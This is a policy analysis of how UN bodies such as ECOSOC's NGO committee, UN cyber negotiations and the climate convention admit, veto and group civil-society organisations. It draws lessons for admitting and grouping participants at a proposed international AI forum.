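The committee lets some GONGOs through, even though its members are rival governments with a motive to expose each other's. The groups whose four-yearly reports it noted in 2025, according to the United Nations document, include the China Association for Science and Technology, which works under the leadership of the Communist Party, and a Moroccan environmental foundation that bears the king's name and has his sister as its president. Both may well have useful expertise, but neither is likely to contradict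 its government. Members may leave each other's GONGOs alone for fear of retaliation, since any member can hold up any applicant.

Staff or peers could apply a published test for GONGOs. They might ask who appoints the board, who funds the group, and whether it has ever disagreed with its government in public. They can answer the first two questions from documents. The third is unfair to genuine groups in countries where public disagreement leads to prison, so a record of disagreement should count in a group's favour, but the lack of one should never count against it.

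### Taking status away

Most groups that lose consultative status lose it over paperwork. NGOs must report on their activities every four years, and in mid-2025 the committee proposed suspending 204 groups and removing 239 for missing reports. Far fewer groups lose their status because a government complained.

On 26 January 2026 Algeria complained about two organisations. It alleged that Il Cenacolo, an Italian group, was not on Italy's register of NGOs and was making politically motivated statements at the Human Rights Council. It accused CIRAC, a Geneva group that promotes the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, of selling UN passes and speaking on matters outside its expertise. Four days later Algeria asked the committee to withdraw Il Cenacolo's status and suspend CIRAC's for a year. CIRAC's reply had arrived that morning, in French. Switzerland, where CIRAC is based, asked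 for time to translate it, and Israel moved to adjourn the decision. That motion failed, and the committee backed Algeria by eleven votes to four, with one abstention and three members absent.

ECOSOC took up both cases on 10 June. Switzerland, speaking for 36 states, complained that the two groups had received no clear written reasons and that the committee had spent only a few hours on their answers. But nobody asked for a vote, and the Council adopted both decisions without objection. Algeria defended the process afterwards, in remarks recorded by UN Transcripts' *Economic and Social Council* (2026). It said that four days was the standard time for a reply, that committee members had evidence outside observers had not seen, and that none of the governments that voted against had sought clarification during those four days.

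That last remark is a fair criticism of the governments that complained, but it does not excuse how the committee treated the two NGOs. Algeria may have been right about the facts. Outsiders can't judge, because only committee members received the full evidence. But on 29 May, four months after voting to suspend CIRAC, the committee was still sending it questions about its board's membership and a 2019 leadership dispute. The committee should have asked those questions before the vote. Il Cenacolo must now wait at least three years to reapply.

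CIVICUS Lens wrongly calls the January vote unprecedented. Switzerland dated the last such measures to 2021, and Symank describes three withdrawals that the committee recommended in 2017 at Turkey's request. Turkey had closed the organisations after the coup attempt of July 2016 and argued that they no longer existed, although one still had an office in New York, according to the United States. Resolution 1996/31 entitles an NGO in this position to written reasons and a chance to respond, but the committee voted not to apply that provision. Symank also found that in the ten years to 2017 ECOSOC had followed every recommendation to withdraw or suspend a group's status after a complaint. ECOSOC has sometimes added groups that its committee left out, but it has a poor record of protecting those the committee wants to remove.

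Part of the case against Il Cenacolo concerned what it had said at the Human Rights Council, and Algeria later raised allegations against four more African and Swiss groups. Other NGOs that see this may decide to say less, even if they keep their own status. IISD's *ECOSOC Commences 2027 Cycle Under Algeria’s Presidency* (2026) reports that in July 2026 ECOSOC elected Algeria's ambassador as its president for the following session. A president does not control how the Council votes, but the appointment is unlikely to reassure the groups concerned.

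### Who will vet until 2030

ECOSOC elected the committee's next members on 8 April 2026, for terms from 2027 to 2030. Twenty countries stood for the 19 seats. Four of the five regions put up exactly as many candidates as they had seats, so the only contest was in Eastern Europe. Estonia and Ukraine won seats there with 44 and 38 votes, and Belarus lost with 23.

The alliance behind CIVICUS Lens also rates how free people are to organise and protest in each country, and classes 13 of the 19 new members as closed or repressed. Freedom House, an American research organisation, rates five of the 19 as free, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Repressive states secure most seats on UN’s NGO Committee* (2026). The five are Estonia, Israel, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

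These ratings are only a rough guide to how a government behaves on the committee. The United States caused more deferrals than China in mid-2025. Israel and the UK opposed the withdrawals of January 2026, but both asked questions on 29 May that held up applicants. Pakistan, China and India together asked about half of all questions in 2026, and only Pakistan is leaving. Algeria is also leaving, as are Chile and Costa Rica, which voted against the withdrawals. The new committee is unlikely to defer many fewer groups than the old one.

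### Proposals for reform

Maithili Pai, who follows the committee for ISHR, proposed several reforms in an interview with CIVICUS Lens. The smaller ones would let applicants answer questions online and limit the questions to the grounds in Resolution 1996/31. Pai would also like UN staff to assess applications on technical grounds, with closer oversight from ECOSOC. In the longer term, an independent expert body or the secretariat could take over the decisions entirely. CIVICUS Lens wants every region to hold a contested election for its committee seats.

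Online answers would be the easiest of these to introduce. An applicant that wants to speak to the committee must travel to New York, and in February 2026 the committee cancelled a question-and-answer session after some had made the trip. But letting applicants answer more quickly doesn't stop a government from asking another question. Confining questions to the resolution's grounds would also achieve less than it seems, because those grounds cover finances, membership and governance, and China could have justified most of its questions on 29 May under one of them.

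Contested elections have kept out some hostile governments, including Russia in 2022. But they can't solve the problem of deferrals as long as a single member can cause one. Even if eighteen members were sympathetic, the nineteenth could still delay an application by asking about the applicant's latest board meeting.

A limit on questioning would do more. Members might get two sessions to ask whatever they like, and then the chair would have to call a vote. Some groups would lose, and a hostile majority could reject within a year a group that might otherwise have been approved. But governments would have to oppose applicants openly, and ECOSOC would have a definite decision to overturn.

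Any of these changes needs the consent of governments that benefit from the present arrangement. Algeria told ECOSOC in June 2026 that discussions of the committee's working methods belong within the committee. The committee sent the Council a draft decision in 2024, "Improving the work of the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations" (United Nations, 2024), but two years later its approval rate for deferred applications fell to what ISHR calls a record low. Handing the work to UN staff would also take money that the UN doesn't have. The head of the NGO Branch warned in January 2026 that the office was shrinking and might be unable to support even the existing committee.

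A new AI forum has no existing committee to persuade, so it could have staff check each application against published criteria within six months and send doubtful cases to a small panel of independent experts and people from admitted groups. Governments could still submit evidence of fraud or of a front organisation, as long as the applicant saw it and had a month to reply. The panel would publish its reasons. It could also hear complaints against groups already admitted. Under this arrangement, CIRAC would not have faced a four-day deadline.

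This would require a budget for staff, and a forum without one will be tempted to admit every group that already has consultative status with ECOSOC. That would save a lot of work and let in more than 6,000 organisations at once. But a group blocked by China or India at ECOSOC would then start at a disadvantage at the AI forum, even if neither government had any say in the forum's admissions.

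## Deciding whether governments may object

A group whose application ECOSOC's NGO committee keeps deferring can still apply to attend a single conference. Many UN meetings accept applications from organisations without consultative status, including universities and companies, and admit them under a no-objection procedure. ISHR traces the procedure's spread at UN headquarters to at least a 2013 meeting on disability. The procedure is much quicker than the committee's review, because governments consider the whole list at once and silence counts as consent. In its strictest form, though, it lets a single government keep out any applicant.

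### What happens after an objection

The Summit of the Future, a UN meeting of world leaders in September 2024, is a typical case. The UN's liaison office for NGOs processed the applications and drew up a list, which the President of the General Assembly sent to member states. They had five days to object, according to UN-Habitat's *Recent cases on stakeholder engagement in United Nations Conferences* (2024). In the covering letter, the President set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 25 June and said silence would count as agreement (UN General Assembly, 2024). A small diplomatic mission can't investigate a long list of unfamiliar names in five days, so most objections probably come from governments that already had a particular applicant in mind.

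The President's office then removed the groups that had drawn an objection and sent the remaining names to the Assembly. Outsiders had no right to learn who had objected or why. A member state could ask for the "general basis" of an objection, but only that state and the President's office would receive the answer. In the Assembly, one government proposed an amendment to restore the blocked groups, and they got in.

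That was possible because the Assembly had kept the final decision for itself. Unless the full membership decides, other governments can't overrule an objection, which makes it a veto.

### Three digital negotiations

Three UN processes on digital security attracted similar applicants but had different rules. A working group on the security of information technology met from 2021 to 2025 to discuss how states should behave in cyberspace. A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, replaced it in 2026. A separate committee negotiated the UN's cybercrime convention, starting in 2022.

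| | Working group | Global Mechanism | Cybercrime committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants open to objection | 86 | 92 | 218 entries, with a few duplicates |
| Blocked | 32 (37%) | 50 (54%) | No NGOs, in the end |
| Known objectors | Mainly Russia and Ukraine | Russia (43 groups) and a few others | Not named in the published documents |
| Who can overrule an objection | Nobody | All member states, by consensus | The committee |

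Governments kept Microsoft, the World Economic Forum and other applicants out of the working group, according to CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns*. They also kept out Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank whose cybersecurity expert, Alexandra Paulus, told SC Media in *Major tech groups, nonprofits iced out of UN working group* that Russia and Ukraine had cast most of the vetoes. Russia mostly blocked American and other Western organisations, while Ukraine mostly blocked groups based in Russia or aligned with it. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies that also failed to get in, complained that governments were vetoing groups for their affiliations and locations.

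Ukraine was fighting a Russian invasion and had good reason to distrust organisations close to Moscow. But the rule let each country exclude experts from the other side, and the remaining governments could then hear from neither. Other governments seem to have been more restrained. Three of the first ten names on the United Nations' *List of non-governmental entities* (2025), which covers the working group's last session, are Iranian technology companies, and any Western government could have blocked them.

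The Global Mechanism kept the single-government veto. Under the rules published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a group applies during a yearly window and, if accepted, stays accredited for the rest of a five-year cycle. A government that objects must tell the Chair, but it gives its reasons only "on a voluntary basis". The Chair passes whatever it learns to all member states and consults them for up to three months. After that, the Chair can propose admitting the blocked groups, but only if there is consensus, so the objecting government can also veto the reversal.

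*Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that governments blocked 50 of the 92 applicants in the first window and almost never gave a reason. Russia objected to 43, including think tanks, universities, security companies and civil society groups, so other governments must have blocked at least seven that Russia had not objected to. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* adds that many of the blocked groups had contributed to UN cyber talks for years.

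Hakmeh and Kaspar, who both belong to organisations that governments blocked, call this a "blanket bar". That is an overstatement, since Russia did not object to 49 of the 92. Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), a protest by more than 30 organisations and experts, predicts disproportionate harm to civil society in the "Global Majority", roughly the developing world. That may prove right, but its list of affected regions leaves out Africa. Blocked groups can still send written comments and join the Mechanism's informal thematic groups, because objections apply only to formal meetings.

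The cybercrime committee followed a different procedure, set out in the UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2021). Its Chair drew up a list of applicants, governments could object, and the committee then made the final decision. Delegates disagreed about this when the Assembly debated the committee's rules in May 2021. One delegate, quoted by UN Press, defended an amendment by saying that it "gives power back to its members".

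Governments also had much longer to review the names. The timeline from UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, runs from a first list on 6 December 2021 to a decision on 24 February 2022, with an extended deadline and a revised list in between. The day before the decision, Costa Rica proposed admitting every applicant. The annex to its proposal, issued in Chinese as the United Nations' *哥斯达黎加：对决定草案 A/AC.291/L.5 的修正* (2022), lists Microsoft, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Russian security company Kaspersky and an academy of Russia's interior ministry. On 1 March, Human Rights Watch (2022) told the committee it was pleased that every NGO that applied had been able to register.

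One of those NGOs was the Swiss-based CyberPeace Institute. A government vetoed it at the working group, where members could not overturn a veto by a vote. The two bodies dealt with different subjects, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is hard to see what about the institute would make it acceptable in one and not the other.

Admitting everybody can mean admitting organizations with no obvious connection to cybercrime. Costa Rica's list also included a Ugandan secondary school and a Nigerian company called Julbenesz Global Couture. A forum short of seats would have reason to check that applicants are relevant, but its staff can do that without giving anyone a veto.

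### The arithmetic of one objection

Governments agreed in the Global Mechanism's rules to use objections "judiciously", but many applicants could be blocked even if each government rarely objects. Suppose that each of the UN's 193 member states has a 0.5% chance of objecting to any given applicant, independently of the others. With 92 applicants a year, a typical government would object to about one group every two years. The chance that no government objects to a given applicant would be 0.995^193, or about 38%. Since one objection is enough to block an applicant, about 62% of applicants would be blocked.

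Requiring more objections changes the result quickly:

| Objections needed to block | Share of applicants blocked |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 97 (a majority) | Practically none |

On these assumptions, a forum that asked for five objections would get nearly all the benefit of one that asked for a majority.

Real objections aren't independent, however, partly because they are concentrated. Russia objected to 47% of the applicants in 2026, more than ninety times the rate assumed above, while most governments seem to have objected to none. If Russia had been the only objector, a rule requiring two objections to exclude an applicant would have let everyone in.

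But governments have allies. If a forum required two or three objections, Russia would probably find them, because 15 governments voted for its position on NGO access in a General Assembly vote in May 2025. A threshold of 20 would be harder to reach, and the climate convention's threshold of a third of the governments present would be harder still.

Some applicants also run a greater risk than others. A charity that teaches pensioners to choose better passwords will probably offend no government, while a group that investigates state hacking may offend several. Even under a majority rule, a group that exposes the buyers of a certain kind of surveillance software could lose a vote if most governments buy it. A majority rule therefore mainly protects groups that few governments oppose, though on the record so far, most of the groups that governments have blocked fit that description.

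### Whether the veto opens doors

Defenders of the veto can argue that some governments would prefer to admit no outside groups, and agree to open a process only because they can exclude the groups they fear most. If so, abolishing the veto might leave a forum with no civil society participation rather than more.

The history of the Global Mechanism gives this argument some support. Before governments settled its rules in 2025, Canada and Chile proposed deciding contested applications by majority vote as a last resort. The think tank interface counted 41 states in favor, but the proposal failed. Governments had to agree on the rules by consensus, so a determined opponent could have delayed all of them. In return for accepting the veto, supporters of civil society got yearly application windows, dedicated sessions in which accredited groups can speak, and 42 applicants admitted in the first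 year.

Elsewhere, governments that lost the veto stayed in the process. In May 2025, draft rules for a General Assembly meeting on youth gave the Assembly the final say on which NGOs could take part. Russia moved to remove that provision, and Canada pointed out that 18 earlier resolutions had used the same wording. According to UN Press' *Member States Diverge over Civil Society Participation*, Russia lost by 76 votes to 15, with 47 abstentions, and then joined the consensus on the resolution as a whole. At the cybercrime committee, Russia had even more reason to stay, because it had proposed the treaty.

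Offering governments a right to object has also failed to win their agreement to admit NGOs. In January 2026 governments met in Vienna to write the rules for the conference that will oversee the cybercrime convention. Most of the proposed compromises would have admitted NGOs with consultative status automatically and let states object to other NGOs. Ian Tennant, of the Global Initiative against Transnational Organized Crime, reports that none of them won consensus. Russia and the African Group wanted much stricter vetting, and some states rejected any version that admitted outsiders to the technical working groups. On the last day the African Group formally rejected the chair's final compromise. The next formal session is in January 2027.

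The veto may be worth accepting in a body that can act only by consensus, if no less harmful option would work. It is much harder to justify in a body that can vote, such as the General Assembly, which set up the UN's AI Dialogue and could keep the final say over any objections in 2027.

In the May 2025 debate, Russia's delegate made a different argument, that NGOs are supposed to go through rigorous vetting by the NGO committee and that letting in groups without consultative status undermines that procedure. The draft even invited vetted NGOs to "attend" the youth meeting and unvetted ones to "participate". This is a fair complaint about the drafting. The UK replied that the conference's secretariat reviews these applicants too, and that many groups would gladly go through the NGO committee if it would decide on their applications.

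The prospect of a vote can also lead governments to drop their objections. In October 2022 two states tried to keep three NGOs out of a conference on the UN's treaty against organised crime. The EU asked for a vote, and governments admitted the three by 57 to 7, with 34 abstentions. According to the UNCAC Coalition, a network of anti-corruption groups, another state had dropped its objections to three more NGOs a few days earlier. The timing suggests that it didn't want to defend those objections in public. At the Global Mechanism, where governments cannot overrule an objection, Hakmeh and Kaspar saw little prospect of withdrawals before the July session.

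The conference also ruled that admitting observers is a procedural matter, so a simple majority is enough. The ruling made no difference that day, since 57 to 7 is well over two-thirds, but it will help applicants the next time a vote is close. Losing such votes may also have made some governments more determined to write a firm veto into the rules of newer bodies.

Interface wants governments to be required to give specific reasons for their objections, and the Chair to publish who objected to whom. Both would help a blocked group respond. At the Mechanism's July plenary, a stakeholder speaker also asked governments to disclose the basis of their objections, and the UN transcript records thanks to the EU and its members for setting an example. But publicity influences only governments that are embarrassed by it, and Russia showed no sign of minding when its 43 objections became public.

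If governments insist on a right to object, an AI forum could accept objections only with published reasons, give the applicant time to reply, and then hold one vote on all the contested groups together. A single vote would help small groups. A union of Kenyan data labellers, for example, might not find a government willing to take up its individual case, but it would benefit if one defended the whole list, as Costa Rica did.

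## Sorting the admitted into constituencies

An organiser who admits every qualifying group soon has more groups than the agenda can hold. The climate convention had 4,081 admitted observer organisations at the end of 2025, according to UNFCCC's *Arrangements for intergovernmental meetings* (2026). Two-minute statements from all of them would take more than five days without a break. The convention therefore gives speaking turns to its nine constituencies rather than to individual groups. Whoever draws up the list of constituencies strongly influences which interests get a turn.

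### How nine groups became constituencies

The nine constituencies developed gradually, without a plan for all of them at the start. Business and environmental groups set up regular contacts with governments and the secretariat while states were still negotiating the convention, and the secretariat acknowledged them as constituencies. Six more groups gained full recognition between 1995 and 2011.

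The categories are older than most of the constituencies. They mirror the "major groups" that the UN named at the 1992 Rio summit (Sharman, 2025, *Recognising differentiated affectedness within a global demos*). The UN therefore had a category for trade unions sixteen years before unions had a constituency at the climate talks. The order in which groups gained constituencies probably reflects when each was organised enough to ask for one.

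Groups that request recognition as a constituency don't always get full status. Farmers requested recognition in the same round as women and young people, according to a 2011 UNFCCC leaflet, but UNFCCC (2023) still listed them as provisional. A provisional constituency does, however, operate much like a full one.

The secretariat recognises some interests missing from the Rio list as "informal groups", which get some support during sessions but not all the privileges of a constituency. Faith organisations, parliamentarians and education groups gained this status in 2014. CBM Global's *Global Breakthrough–Persons with Disabilities Secure Official Recognition in Climate Negotiations* (2026) reports that disabled people's organisations gained it in late February 2026, after a campaign that began around the Paris conference of 2015.

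The disability caucus now wants to become a full constituency. It argues that the UN disability convention already obliges governments to involve disabled people in decisions that affect them. *Disability inclusive climate action gains momentum at SB64* (Barrell, 2026) reports that Guatemala, Kenya and the African Group backed the request in June 2026. But the UNFCCC's draft conclusions from the end of that session mention the group only once, in a passage on diversity among observers, and do not make it a constituency.

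Slow admissions also weaken the caucus's claim. The caucus has more than 120 member organisations, but International Disability Alliance's *Climate action* counts only 12 that the convention had admitted. A survey by the European Disability Forum (2026) found 18, with another 13 applying. Those 13 may have to wait a while, because about 1,250 applications from all kinds of groups were pending in March 2026.

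### What recognition brings

Each constituency has one or more focal points, who are its official contacts with the secretariat. They pass on information, hold daily meetings during sessions, arrange meetings with officials, put names on the speakers' list and help members with logistics. They also help the secretariat choose who attends small workshops. Joining a constituency is optional, and a group can belong to several or write to the secretariat directly.

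Recognition matters most when space is limited. The secretariat reserves one seat for each constituency in negotiation meetings, and many other events admit only two representatives from each. The governments that hosted the 2024 and 2025 conferences also met monthly with the constituencies beforehand. Groups outside the nine constituencies have no such routine access to the hosts.

Governments have no duty to act on what a constituency tells them, or even to stay and listen. Lamontagne and Berthelet, who attended the 2023 conference as doctoral students, report in *Access and exclusion* (2024) that focal points too often spoke in the last minutes of a meeting, after most delegates had left and the chair had cut the speaking time. Constituencies also don't use every opportunity to take part. In 2024 and 2025, only seven of the nine had members in the working groups of the convention's technology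 committee, and a constituency with a handful of active members can't send someone to every group.

### Organisations, constituencies or people

Trade unions make up 0.5% of the NGOs in a breakdown that UNFCCC prepared for a review of observer participation in 2022. According to UNFCCC's discussion paper for the same review, *Representation and equitable access*, the trade union constituency represents 200 million workers in 163 countries. Both figures can be right because the breakdown counts a global union federation as one organisation, the same as an institute with five staff.

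The table applies the published shares to the 2,902 NGOs that the convention had admitted by then. The breakdown gives no separate figures for women's groups, local authorities and farmers, so the table assigns them the remainder.

| Constituency | Share of admitted NGOs | Approximate number | Seats in a negotiation meeting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environmental groups | 42.1% | 1,220 | 1 |
| Research and independent | 24.9% | 720 | 1 |
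| Business and industry | 12.4% | 360 | 1 |
| Youth | 4.4% | 130 | 1 |
| Indigenous peoples | 2.8% | 80 | 1 |
| Trade unions | 0.5% | 15 | 1 |
| Women, local authorities and farmers | 5.3% | 150 | 3 |
| No constituency | 7.6% | 220 | 0 |

The smaller numbers are rough. A UNFCCC leaflet from May 2022 says the constituencies cover about 99% of admitted organisations, which is hard to reconcile with 7.6% being outside them.

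When a forum gives each constituency one seat, unions get one seat in nine. They would get one in 200 if seats were proportional to the number of organisations. About 15 union bodies share the union seat, while about 1,220 environmental groups share another, so each union body's share of a seat is roughly 80 times that of each environmental group.

Counting people would change the result again. According to the discussion paper, the women's constituency speaks for half the population, about twenty times as many people as the unions represent. But union members have joined a union and can usually vote out its leaders, while most women have never heard of the women's constituency. A forum that counted everyone a group claims to speak for would give the most weight to the groups that make the broadest claims.

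Groups can game any of these units. A movement can register its local branches separately if organisations are the unit, and a large constituency can split in two to gain a second seat if constituencies are. One seat per constituency still seems the best of these rules for small groups with a lot at stake, but it only works if somebody can refuse a request for a new constituency.

### The research on affected people's organisations

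Most of the later constituencies consist largely of affected people's organisations. Sharman's article is the main study of what the UNFCCC has given them. It combines democratic theory with the convention's documents and earlier case studies. Sharman did not interview participants or measure influence, so the article is better evidence of the formal openings that groups gained than of what they achieved with them.

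Sharman borrows a classification from the researcher Markus Hasl. Under a "subordination" model, affected people take part through the general NGO channel. Under "parity" they have their own delegation alongside other NGOs, and under "priority" that delegation also has extra powers. The climate convention uses all three, depending on the group:

| Group | Own constituency | Further opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
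| Indigenous peoples | 2001 | Half the seats on a working group, from 2018 |
| Women and gender | 2011 | A standing agenda item, from 2012, and a gender action plan |
| Youth | 2011 | A youth champion attached to the conference presidency, from 2023 |
| Trade unions | 2008 | Nothing significant |
| Farmers | Provisional | Nothing significant |
| Migrants, displaced people, older people, the urban and rural poor | No | None |

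Sharman thinks groups should have a say in proportion to how strongly a decision affects them, because equal treatment lets a majority with little at stake ignore a minority with a great deal at stake. This proposal goes further than the all-affected principle, which only covers who should be included. Many countries already accept something similar when they let a town decide its own planning questions, even though people elsewhere have some interest in them.

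One difficulty is that the most affected group changes with the agenda. Islanders may have the most to lose in talks on compensation for climate damage, and coal miners in talks on closing mines. Another is that somebody has to compare different kinds of harm. The political theorist David Held proposed ranking threats to life first, lost economic, cultural and political opportunities second, and obstacles to self-expression third. His ranking leaves unclear how to classify the harm to a people who would survive a move inland but lose their burial grounds and, eventually, their language.

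Sharman accepts that no neutral scale exists, and proposes that an institution stay open to new claimants, let them make their own case and revise its arrangements regularly. This is sensible, but it doesn't help much when two groups want the last seat. It also favours groups that are already good at making a case, as Sharman acknowledges.

### How much recognition explains

The indigenous peoples' constituency has gained the most from its status. In 2015 the decision that adopted the Paris Agreement set up the Local Communities and Indigenous Peoples Platform to bring traditional, indigenous and local knowledge into the convention's work. In 2018 governments created a working group to run the platform. The group is a formal body of the convention, and its seats are divided equally between states and indigenous peoples' organisations. Few observers in the UN sit on equal terms with governments.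 But the working group mainly shares knowledge, and only governments adopt the convention's decisions.

Recognition can't be the whole explanation. Indigenous peoples had been a constituency for fourteen years before the platform existed, and trade unions have been one for eighteen years without getting anything similar. Linda Wallbott and Eugenia Recio, whose work Sharman draws on, studied an earlier success by indigenous groups in the negotiations on REDD+, a scheme to reward developing countries for protecting forests. They attribute it to the way the groups presented themselves, as people with rights and with knowledge that governments needed. A constituency gave them a regular place to make that argument.

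For gender, the timing is more consistent with recognition having had an effect. Governments made gender and climate change a standing agenda item in 2012, a year after the women's constituency gained full status, and later adopted an action plan that includes equal participation among its goals. However, both the recognition and the agenda item may have come about because governments already cared about the subject. Young people gained their constituency in the same year as women but had no special role until 2023. The women's constituency also has no extra right to take part in the gender negotiations, though it gained an occasion on which governments have to discuss its subject.

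A group can also get its concerns into a text without being a constituency. Barrell reports that at the June 2026 session, some of the draft text on a fair transition for workers and communities referred to persons with disabilities. But the references were inconsistent, and governments had not agreed on all the wording. On this evidence, recognition helps a group mainly when it also has a persuasive argument and friendly governments.

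### Where the sorting goes wrong

Organisations that attend regularly tend to dominate their constituency. About 65% of observer organisations attend only one session and over 75% attend no more than two, according to research that UNFCCC cites. Those that come every year know the procedures and the officials. In a project report on the 2022 review, UNFCCC records complaints that power dynamics within constituencies may favour well-connected members. The review had a similar problem. Of the 48 people who joined its discussions on fair representation, 13 came from business groups, one from a trade union and one from an indigenous peoples' organisation.

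Constituencies govern themselves without interference from the secretariat. This protects them from governments, but if the focal points ignore a member, that member has nobody to appeal to.

The environmental constituency has split over politics and tactics. The Climate Action Network, which has more than 1,800 members, long spoke for most of it. In 2007 a more radical alliance, Climate Justice Now!, broke away. Two networks, the Climate Action Network and Demand Climate Justice, now represent the constituency. Sharman argues that after the Copenhagen conference of 2009, pressure from the radicals led the larger network to pay more attention to justice and human rights. The two networks can still cooperate, and in June 2026 Demand Climate Justice published a statement that a single speaker had delivered for both.

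The groups outside both networks, about 84% of environmental organisations in the UNFCCC's breakdown, have more reason to complain. When the secretariat is short of staff, it leaves the two networks to hand out tickets for meetings with limited access, so a small conservation charity may have to ask for one from a network it never joined.

Broad labels can also put opponents in the same constituency. Oil producers' associations and solar manufacturers' associations both count as business. "Farmers" could cover a large landowner and the tenant who wants that land redistributed. Both of the farmers' focal points on the UNFCCC's 2023 list came from one body, the World Farmers' Organisation. Sharman names peasants among the groups that arguably deserve their own constituency. A single speaker for a divided constituency will either take one side or say something too vague to be useful.

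Creating more constituencies would let more of these people speak for themselves, but each constituency would have less time. If a chair sets aside half an hour for observers, nine constituencies get three minutes and twenty seconds each, and fifteen get two minutes. The 2022 review considered treating "rights holders", such as indigenous peoples, differently from other stakeholders, but concluded only that the question needed more discussion. Giving rights holders separate treatment would favour groups whose rights are set out in a treaty or declaration, and leave out people whose problems are too new to be covered by one.

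### Constituencies for an AI forum

Many people affected by AI fall into that last group. An AI forum that copied the climate list would reserve a place for farmers but none for illustrators whose work trains image generators, or for people who lose a benefit because of an algorithm's decision. A single civil society constituency would be worse, because the Future of Life Institute and DAIR, which disagreed publicly about a pause in AI training, would have to agree on one speaker.

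Ranking groups by how strongly AI affects them would not settle the matter either. Campaigners who think AI could kill everyone can claim the greatest possible stake on behalf of all humanity. If they are right, no group's stake in preventing that outcome is much larger than any other's. An organiser who ranked groups this way would have to take a position on that risk before the forum had discussed it.

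A better approach is to separate groups whose interests or aims clearly differ. A first list might include:

- companies that develop AI
- other businesses that use it
- workers, including data labellers
- people subject to automated decisions
- artists and writers
- human rights and digital rights groups
- groups concerned with catastrophic risks
- independent researchers

Developers and business users need separate places because they disagree about who should pay when a system fails.

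Some of these constituencies would still include members with conflicting interests. Call centre staff may want companies to automate more slowly, while data labellers depend on the AI industry's growth for their income. When members disagree, a constituency should be able to divide its speaking time between two speakers. It should also have to choose its focal points by a published rule, with no more than one from any organisation.

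The list of constituencies will be wrong in places, so somebody has to be able to add to it. Governments are a poor choice because they could refuse to recognize a group of their critics. Existing constituencies would lose speaking time to each new one, so they have a reason to refuse, although at least three at the UNFCCC have supported the disability caucus. The forum's staff could decide instead, with appeals to the kind of independent panel that might also settle doubtful admissions.

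The criteria should be easy for a new movement to meet. Applicants might have to show a distinct interest, a fair way of choosing speakers, and a minimum number of admitted organisations from several regions. A minimum of ten would be safer than twenty, which would have excluded the climate convention's trade unions. Staff could grant provisional status within a few months and make a final decision after two sessions, so no group spends twelve years on probation as the farmers did.

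## Sharing out places and getting people there

A constituency can put forward only people who have come to the conference, and many admitted groups send nobody. The climate convention had admitted 3,907 NGOs by COP30 in November 2025, according to Gilliver's Euronews report *Who gets a seat at the table?* UNFCCC's *List of participants* (2025) records people from only 1,932 NGOs at the venue. Some of the others probably had no reason to go that year, but many groups struggle to get visas or pay for the trip.

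NGOs that do attend often have to leave most of their team at home, because the number of admitted NGOs has grown much faster than the space. The UN climate convention (UNFCCC) had admitted 1,376 by 2010 and 2,872 by COP26 in 2021. According to the UNFCCC, the first thousand took 14 years to admit, the second thousand eight and the third four.

The table uses three messages from the UNFCCC secretariat to observers: *Quota allocation* (2024), a 2025 message with the same title, and *Quota allocation in the Online Registration System* (2026). The places are for NGOs and intergovernmental organisations combined.

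| Session | Groups asking for places | People they nominated | Places | Places per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COP29, Baku, November 2024 | About 2,100 | Over 39,000 | 9,500 | 4.5 |
| COP30, Belém, November 2025 | About 2,400 | Over 39,000 | 9,500 | 4.0 |
| Mid-year talks, Bonn, June 2026 | Over 1,000 | About 12,500 | 2,000 | Under 2 |

Groups nominated 39,000 people for COP29, an average of 19 each, but not all of them were necessarily ready to fly to Baku, because groups that expect their requests to be cut have a reason to ask for more places than they need. In UNFCCC's *Options for increasing the participation of observer organizations from developing countries* (2024), the secretariat complains that organisations rich enough to rent a pavilion often request places for hundreds of possible speakers.

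The shortage of places is worst at the mid-year talks in Bonn, where the number of groups attending rose from 377 in 2018 to 839 in 2025. UNFCCC warns that once 2,000 groups apply, each will get one place at most.

### How the secretariat sets quotas

Each organisation enters its nominees in an online system by a deadline. The secretariat then gives it a quota of places, and the organisation chooses which nominees to confirm. According to the UNFCCC manual for the system, quotas depend on the number of nominations, the history of engagement, the capacity of the venue and any health rules. The secretariat doesn't explain how it weighs these factors when it announces the quotas, and observers have asked it to be more open about them. An organisation can ask for a larger quota, but the secretariat told applicants for the June 2026 talks that it had not met every such request in recent years.

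Different people can use the same place on different days. An NGO with two places could send 24 people to a 12-day conference, two at a time. *COP 29 operations statistics* (2025) says this system raised attendance above the quota, with 11,276 observers for 9,508 places. But the 11,276 include 1,991 people from UN agencies, and the quota seems to cover only NGOs and intergovernmental organisations. Excluding UN staff, 9,285 observers attended. At least 200 places therefore went unused, even though most groups had asked for more. The number of unused places was probably much higher, since some people shared a place.

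The secretariat has suggested letting groups hand back places they don't intend to use, so that it can give them to organisations from developing countries. But when it sets quotas, it already assumes that some people won't turn up. If groups returned their spare places, it would have to start with smaller quotas.

### The change for COP29

Half of the observers at COP28 came from the UN's Western group, whose countries have about 12% of the world's population, according to Climate Home News' *Bigger share of COP29 badges for Global South NGOs upsets rich-country groups* (2024). In June 2024 governments asked the UN climate secretariat to encourage more diverse observers, and it changed the algorithm that allocates badges. The Western group received 40% of the first 8,000 places for COP29.

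Some groups noticed the difference immediately. The Caribbean Climate-Smart Accelerator, which usually got three badges, got six. Climate Observatory, a Brazilian think tank that used to get one or two badges no matter how many it requested, asked for eight and got seven. Citizens' Climate International, an American group that leads a joint delegation, went from about twelve badges to two.

A coordinator of the research constituency complained to the head of the secretariat about a "drastic reduction" for groups from rich countries. The new algorithm probably caused less of that reduction than the smaller venue in Baku did. If Western groups had half of the 11,691 places at COP28, they had about 5,850. Half of the first 8,000 places for COP29 would have been 4,000, but they got 3,200. On this rough calculation, Western groups initially lost about 1,850 places because there were fewer to share,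 and another 800 because of the algorithm. The secretariat still had 1,500 places to hand out later.

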